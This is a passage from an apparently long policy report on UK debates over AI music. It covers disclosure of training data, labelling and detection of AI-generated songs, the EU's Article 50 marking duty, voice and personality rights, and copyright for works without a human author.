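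Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, told the UK government that documentation was no great burden with the right tools, and that its well-documented datasets were the most downloaded. But people who put datasets on Hugging Face have chosen to share them, so their experience is a poor guide to how disclosure would affect a company that regards its data as a commercial advantage.

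OpenAI argued on commercial grounds that it spends heavily on selecting and refining its data, and that competitors could learn from a list of individual works. Google added that detailed disclosure might help people attack its models. These objections are more convincing than the one about cost, but they apply to publishing a record, not to keeping one. UK Music's wording is awkward because it falls somewhere between keeping a record and publishing one. If every label, publisher and songwriter could browse the whole list, it would not stay secret for long.

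Some respondents to the government's consultation suggested two levels of disclosure. Developers would publicly list the datasets they used, but would reveal individual works only to a rights holder checking for a specific breach. One model is the "subject access request", which people already use to find out what personal data a company holds about them. The songwriter in the example would send in her recording and get an answer about that recording alone. This would give her most of what UK Music wanted without showing OpenAI's competitors which other works it used.

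Answering requests about training material would still create work, because a large publisher could ask about its whole catalogue. The Startup Coalition doubted that software could answer such requests accurately, and said that small firms could not spare staff to check by hand. Parliament could exempt small firms, but an exemption based on size might have covered Suno and Udio, which were young start-ups when the major labels sued them in 2024 and whose records the labels most wanted to see.

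Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition also asked what the point of disclosure was if it could not lead to payment for individual rights holders. One answer is that it would help companies that already pay. Newton-Rex said he knew of investors who had turned down companies for licensing their training data when competitors did not. If those competitors had to reveal what they used, training without licences would become riskier and investors might reconsider.

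Disclosure rules also have an advantage over copyright when a developer trains abroad. Parliament can make disclosure a condition of selling an AI product in Britain, wherever the training took place, as the EU has done for its own market. But some companies may stay away. Meta warned that burdensome rules would discourage developers from releasing models. Newton-Rex said he was "perfectly fine with putting them off" if they had taken other people's work, but Guy Gadney, who runs the creative technology company Charismatic.ai, said that even a two-week delay in getting a new model could put British firms behind. And if the copying was lawful where it happened, the songwriter might learn that their work was used and still have no claim.

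### From the Lords amendments to "best practice"

In 2025 the House of Lords tried to make disclosure law by adding a transparency duty to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. Baroness Kidron, a film director and independent peer, led the campaign. Peers voted for the duty by a wide margin in May, but the Commons removed it. According to Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025), she returned on 19 May with a version that could include enforcement powers. It would have required ministers to put draft regulations before Parliament within six months of publishing a report on copyright and AI.

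The Act that passed in June required the report and an economic impact assessment, but not the regulations. Kidron had wanted the report to start a countdown to legislation. The government agreed to write it but kept the power to decide what would follow.

Peers pressed for disclosure again in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries*, published on 6 March 2026. The committee thought voluntary codes alone were unlikely to work. It wanted a statutory duty on large developers to disclose their training material in more detail than the EU's summaries do, with a regulator to enforce it. It also asked ministers to explore confidential disclosure to that regulator, so that a rights holder could ask, without seeing the whole dataset, whether a developer had used a work.

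The UK parliamentary committee's report leaves two large gaps. It does not choose a regulator, although it notes the science secretary's view that Ofcom, the communications regulator, might lack the resources. It also leaves the exact level of detail to talks between developers and rights holders, who had been disagreeing about it for years.

Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, had told the committee that the government had a strong role in "introducing requirements around things like transparency". The UK government was much more cautious in the report it published on 18 March. More than 90% of those who answered the consultation's question on transparency thought developers should disclose their sources, though creative organisations had circulated template answers to the consultation. Ministers agreed that transparency helps rights holders, but proposed only to develop "best practice"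 with industry and other experts, which might inform legislation later. This was an odd choice, because talks on a voluntary code had failed two years earlier and a developer that does not want to reveal its training data can decline to follow best practice.

The government's formal response to the Lords committee on 15 May largely repeated this position, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the committee, welcomed the government's retreat from the opt-out but still wanted it to commit to statutory transparency, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

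Edward Phelan then made the same demand in *Protect creators' rights*, a petition on Parliament's website. It asked for a legal duty to disclose works used in AI training in enough detail for creators to identify their own. The petition passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government response, which came on 27 August. Ministers said they were working out what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. They said they would consider a statutory duty as part of that work, but gave no date for a decision.

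By the autumn it was unclear who would make the decision, because the government had reorganised its departments. On 13 October Dame Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she first asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. She also asked when the government would publish its review of how creators can control their work online, including best practice on disclosure. She requested answers by 30 October, but no reply appears to have been published by early December.

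## Labelling AI music, and the linked demands on voices and copyright

Njoku-Goodwin wanted AI-generated songs to be labelled so that listeners would know how they were made, in addition to training records that would let songwriters find out what music a generator had been trained on. The 2023 position paper suggested "digital watermarking or other identifiers" for the label. It did not specify whether the generator's developer, the person releasing the song or the streaming service should apply it.

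UK Music worried that fans would be "confused or deceived" about whether they were hearing the real thing. In an article quoted by Complete Music Update, Njoku-Goodwin argued that a label "helps not only the creator, but also protects the consumer". He also wanted labels on advertisements and political material. Listeners benefit from a label as soon as they read it, but it helps musicians only if listeners or streaming services then favour other music.

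Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked about watermarks and suggested that the people most in need of regulation might ignore it. Njoku-Goodwin agreed that it was difficult and hoped the technology sector would help. He also said that clear rules on training would make labelling easier. This is true only up to a point, because someone who finds an unlabelled track on a streaming service doesn't know which system made it, or whose training records to check.

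### Labels, metadata, watermarks and detection

The simplest method is a visible label, such as a line on the album page. It works if whoever uploads the song is honest about using AI, or if the streaming service can find out independently.

A generator can also write a "made with AI" label into the file's metadata, the information stored alongside the sound, such as the title and the songwriter's name. A digital signature can show whether anyone has altered the label. But converting the file to another format may delete the metadata, and re-recording the song through a microphone does not copy it, so a file without the label could still be AI music.

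A watermark is a pattern of changes to the sound, too small to hear, that the generator adds and matching software can recognise. It survives ordinary copying better than metadata does, but heavy compression, a change of speed or pitch, or a deliberate attack can damage it. Watermarking also depends on developers choosing to add it, and people who run an open model on their own computers can often switch it off.

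Detection software can identify AI music without the cooperation of the developer or the uploader. Engineers train it on human and AI recordings to recognise the faint traces that generators leave. Deezer, a French streaming service, says it filters out 99.9% of AI-made music, according to RTL's *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (2026). At that rate, it would miss about 90 of the 90,000 AI tracks a day cited in the headline.

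That figure leaves out false alarms, which matter more to musicians. Fully AI-generated tracks make up half of new uploads, according to Paste Magazine's *Over half of new Deezer uploads are AI-generated*, so Deezer must receive roughly 90,000 other tracks a day. If its software wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them, nearly 33,000 tracks a year would get a false label. Detection can also become less accurate when a new generator leaves different traces.

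### Music made partly with AI

The difficulty UK Music has in separating AI-generated music from music made with AI as a tool also affects labelling. In *Artists need protection from the threat posed by AI generated music*, Njoku-Goodwin asked for labels to show whether content "has been generated solely by a computer". On its policy page *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright*, UK Music now asks for a legal duty to label "wholly-AI generated content". Many respondents to the UK government's consultation also preferred to limit labelling rules to such content and treat AI-assisted work with more nuance.

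One of UK Music's own members goes further. The Music Publishers Association's *Artificial Intelligence & Music* says companies that license music should have to publicise their use of generative AI in anything they make public. A third approach lists AI's role in each part of the song, as credits already do for human musicians. The three rules give different results for quite ordinary songs:

| How someone made the song | Label for wholly AI music | Label for any use of AI | Credits for each part |
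|---|---|---|---|
| Typed a description and released the result | Yes | Yes | AI words, tune, voice and instruments |
| Wrote the words and tune, then had AI sing and play them | Probably not | Yes | AI voice and instruments |
| Recorded with a band, then used AI to clean up the vocal | No | Yes | AI post-production |

Deezer's software analyses the recording, so it might well flag the second song as fully AI-generated even though a person wrote it. An uploader could avoid a legal duty limited to wholly AI music by rewriting one line of the lyrics and claiming that the song no longer qualifies. Labelling any use of AI would close that gap, but it would put the same label on the first and third songs, which would tell listeners very little. Credits for each part are the most accurate of the three, provided that people fill them in honestly and listeners look at them.

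### What listeners want and what they can hear

UK Music (2024) reports that 83% of UK adults in a poll it commissioned wanted clear labels on AI-generated songs. Whitestone Insight, a polling company, surveyed 2,110 adults online on 20 and 21 March 2024 and weighted the results to represent the adult population. The sample was large enough, but UK Music wanted the poll for a campaign, and the survey also covered AI firms' use of creators' work and deepfake images of stars such as Taylor Swift. Labels also sound free to respondents, so the result is weak evidence of what people would accept if labelling cost something or sometimes went wrong.

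Deezer (2025) reported the better-known figure that 97% of people can't tell fully AI-generated music from human music. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults aged 18 to 65 in eight countries, including Britain. They heard two AI clips and one human clip, according to TRT World's *Humans no longer able to distinguish AI-generated music from human-made tracks* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reported that all three were rock and that the human clip came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

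The 97% were probably people who failed to judge all three clips correctly, although The Independent described them as failing to pick the human song. Anyone guessing would pick the human song one time in three, so a 3% success rate on that task would be strange. Random guesses of "AI" or "human" would be right for all three clips one time in eight (0.5³ = 12.5%). If "don't know" was also a possible answer, that would fall to about 4%, close to the 3% who passed. The test is decent evidence that people could not tell these three clips apart, but it covers only one genre and one old recording. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the result, because it promotes itself as the service that detects AI music.

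A year later, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that 80% of those surveyed wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. UK Music now asks for less. In the same survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had no fully AI-generated music in their playlists, while Deezer's internal data showed that 57% of users had some. The two figures probably describe different people, since Ipsos surveyed streaming users in general and Deezer's data cover only its own customers. If they did describe the same people, at least 31% of users would be wrong about their own playlists.

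People may also have an AI song in a playlist without listening to much AI music. AI tracks account for only 1–3% of Deezer's streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, according to PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*. At the 85% rate, genuine plays of AI music would make up less than 0.5% of all streams. The fraudsters use fake plays to collect royalties. Labels don't address this fraud, but detection lets Deezer exclude the fake plays when it calculates royalties. In July 2026 Deezer said it would also delete fully AI-generated tracks that people use for fraud or that nobody has played for six months.

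### Deezer and Spotify

When Deezer's software finds a fully AI-generated track, Deezer labels the album and stops recommending the track. According to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), it had kept more than 42 million tracks out of its recommendations and tagged over 14 million albums by October 2026. It plans to add a switch by the end of the year that lets users exclude AI music from their searches.

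Spotify refuses to sort songs into "AI" and "not AI". The law firm Bird & Bird summarised its reasons in 2026: artists may use AI for only some parts of a production, and labelling or demoting their tracks could unfairly put listeners off. In September 2025 Spotify backed an industry standard for credits that show whether AI produced the vocals, the instruments or the post-production, based on information from labels and distributors. Apple Music has announced "transparency tags" and says it will eventually require labels and distributors to declare AI use.

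Spotify is right that AI use comes in degrees, and its credits would be fairer to a songwriter who uses an AI singer than Deezer's label might be. But somebody uploading thousands of generated tracks to collect royalties has no reason to fill in the credits truthfully. Deezer's system can catch that person, but Deezer also stops recommending the tracks it labels, which makes the label a penalty. This may suit UK Music's members, though Njoku-Goodwin asked only for a label.

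AI music can find a real audience too. Breaking Rust, a fully AI-generated country project, topped Spotify's Viral 50 chart in the United States in November 2025, and one of its songs led Billboard's country download chart for three weeks.

### Europe's marking duty and Britain's taskforce

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the output as AI-made in a form that software can read. They need not do so for tools that only assist with standard editing or that don't substantially alter the user's input. The article also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, meaning content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic or creative work, they may disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.

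Article 50 requires the developer of a music generator to put a hidden mark in every song the system produces, but it doesn't require streaming services to read the mark and show it to listeners. If the singer is invented, probably nobody has to tell listeners that the song is AI-generated, because the voice doesn't resemble a real person's. A song that convincingly imitates Drake would need a disclosure, though a line in the credits might be enough. UK Music went further and asked for a label on all AI-generated music released commercially.

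Article 50 began to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, EU negotiators had agreed to give generators already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, so it is too early to judge how well the marks work. The European Commission published the first draft of a voluntary code of practice in December 2025 and planned to finish it by mid-2026. Under the draft, providers would combine several techniques, including metadata and watermarks, because no single one was considered sufficient.

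Britain has no legal duty to label AI-generated content. In March 2026 ministers promised a taskforce to propose best practice, with an interim report in the autumn, according to UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026). In a written answer on 5 June a minister still called it "forthcoming" (UK Parliament (2026)). UK Music's policy page says the government has since established the taskforce, but the chair of the Commons culture committee was still asking about progress in October. No interim report appears to have come out by 5 December. UK Music's main complaint is that the taskforce is working on best practice rather than a legal requirement, a weakness shared by the government's plan for disclosing training material.

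### Voices and false endorsement

Njoku-Goodwin used a case from the 1980s to explain the need for a personality right. Ford wanted Bette Midler for an advertisement, she refused, and the company used a singer who sounded like her. Midler sued. She had no copyright claim, because Ford's advertising agency had a licence for the song and nobody had copied her recording. In 1988 a federal appeals court held that, under Californian law, advertisers may not deliberately imitate a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury later awarded her $400,000.

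A British singer in Midler's position would probably have to sue for passing off. She would need to show that she has a public reputation, that the advertiser misled people into thinking she had approved the product, and that this harmed her. Rihanna won such a case in 2015 against the fashion chain Topshop, which had sold a T-shirt with her photograph on it. The Court of Appeal accepted that buyers would think she had endorsed the shirt, but confirmed that English law gives celebrities no general right to control their image.

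Passing off does little for an unknown session singer, who has no public reputation to protect. The labelling UK Music demanded would also weaken claims by famous artists. If a track is labelled "AI imitation of Drake", few listeners will believe that Drake made it, and his claim that they were misled becomes much weaker. UK Music needed a separate personality right partly for this reason, although the position paper did not make the connection. Njoku-Goodwin described the harm of being imitated as more than commercial, comparing it to an MP seeing themselves on BBC News saying something they had never said.

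Parliament would have to decide how far such a right extends, since a broad one might restrict tribute acts and parodies, which depend on imitation. It would also have to decide whether performers can sell the right, because Equity's members had already signed away AI rights in contracts they did not understand.

The government promised a consultation on digital replicas, which are realistic copies of a person's voice or appearance, for the summer of 2026. It had not begun by 30 November, when Equity published an open letter to Lisa Nandy, now secretary of state for digital, culture, media and sport. The signatories included Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and Judi Dench. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), the union wants a right covering appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement. Under it, professional performers could license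 their likeness for agreed uses and periods, and the time limit should help those who sign a bad contract. Everyone could object to unauthorised replicas.

The letter's claim that there are currently "no protections in place" is too strong. The law already allows claims for passing off, and sharing fake intimate images without permission is already a crime. John Enser, a media lawyer at the firm CMS, said that someone who uses an actor's voice to make a deepfake has probably infringed somebody's intellectual property. But the owner of that property may be a film studio, and he agreed that performers have "no direct protections" against replicas. The department now says the consultation will begin before the end of the year.

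### Copyright without a human author

UK Music's remaining principle, that there should be no copyright without human creativity, conflicts with the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. When a computer generates a musical or other creative work with no human author, the Act treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. Copyright in such a work lasts 50 years from the end of the year it was made, compared with the author's life plus 70 years for an ordinary song. The Music Publishers Association overlooks this rule when it says that no country protects AI-generated musical works.

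The rule may not protect much in practice. Courts require a song to be original, which now means its author's own intellectual creation, and a song with no human author seems unlikely to pass that test. In March 2026 the government proposed to remove the protection unless evidence of its value emerged, while keeping copyright for works made with AI's help. Most people who answered that question in the consultation agreed. The 1988 rule remains in force until Parliament changes the Act.

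Removing it would affect the song more than the recording. British law gives a sound recording its own copyright without requiring originality, and the owner is normally whoever arranged for the recording to be made. Someone who releases a wholly AI-generated track might therefore lose copyright in the song but keep it in the recording. Parliament would also have to change the rules on recordings to apply UK Music's principle fully, and record companies might be less keen on that.

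The proposal also gives uploaders a reason to mislabel their songs. If AI-assisted songs have copyright and wholly AI-generated songs do not, an uploader who marks a song as wholly AI-generated admits that anyone may copy it. The uploader could avoid that label, and might keep some of the copyright, by falsely claiming to have written a few lines of the lyrics. A detector that analyses only the sound could not disprove the claim.
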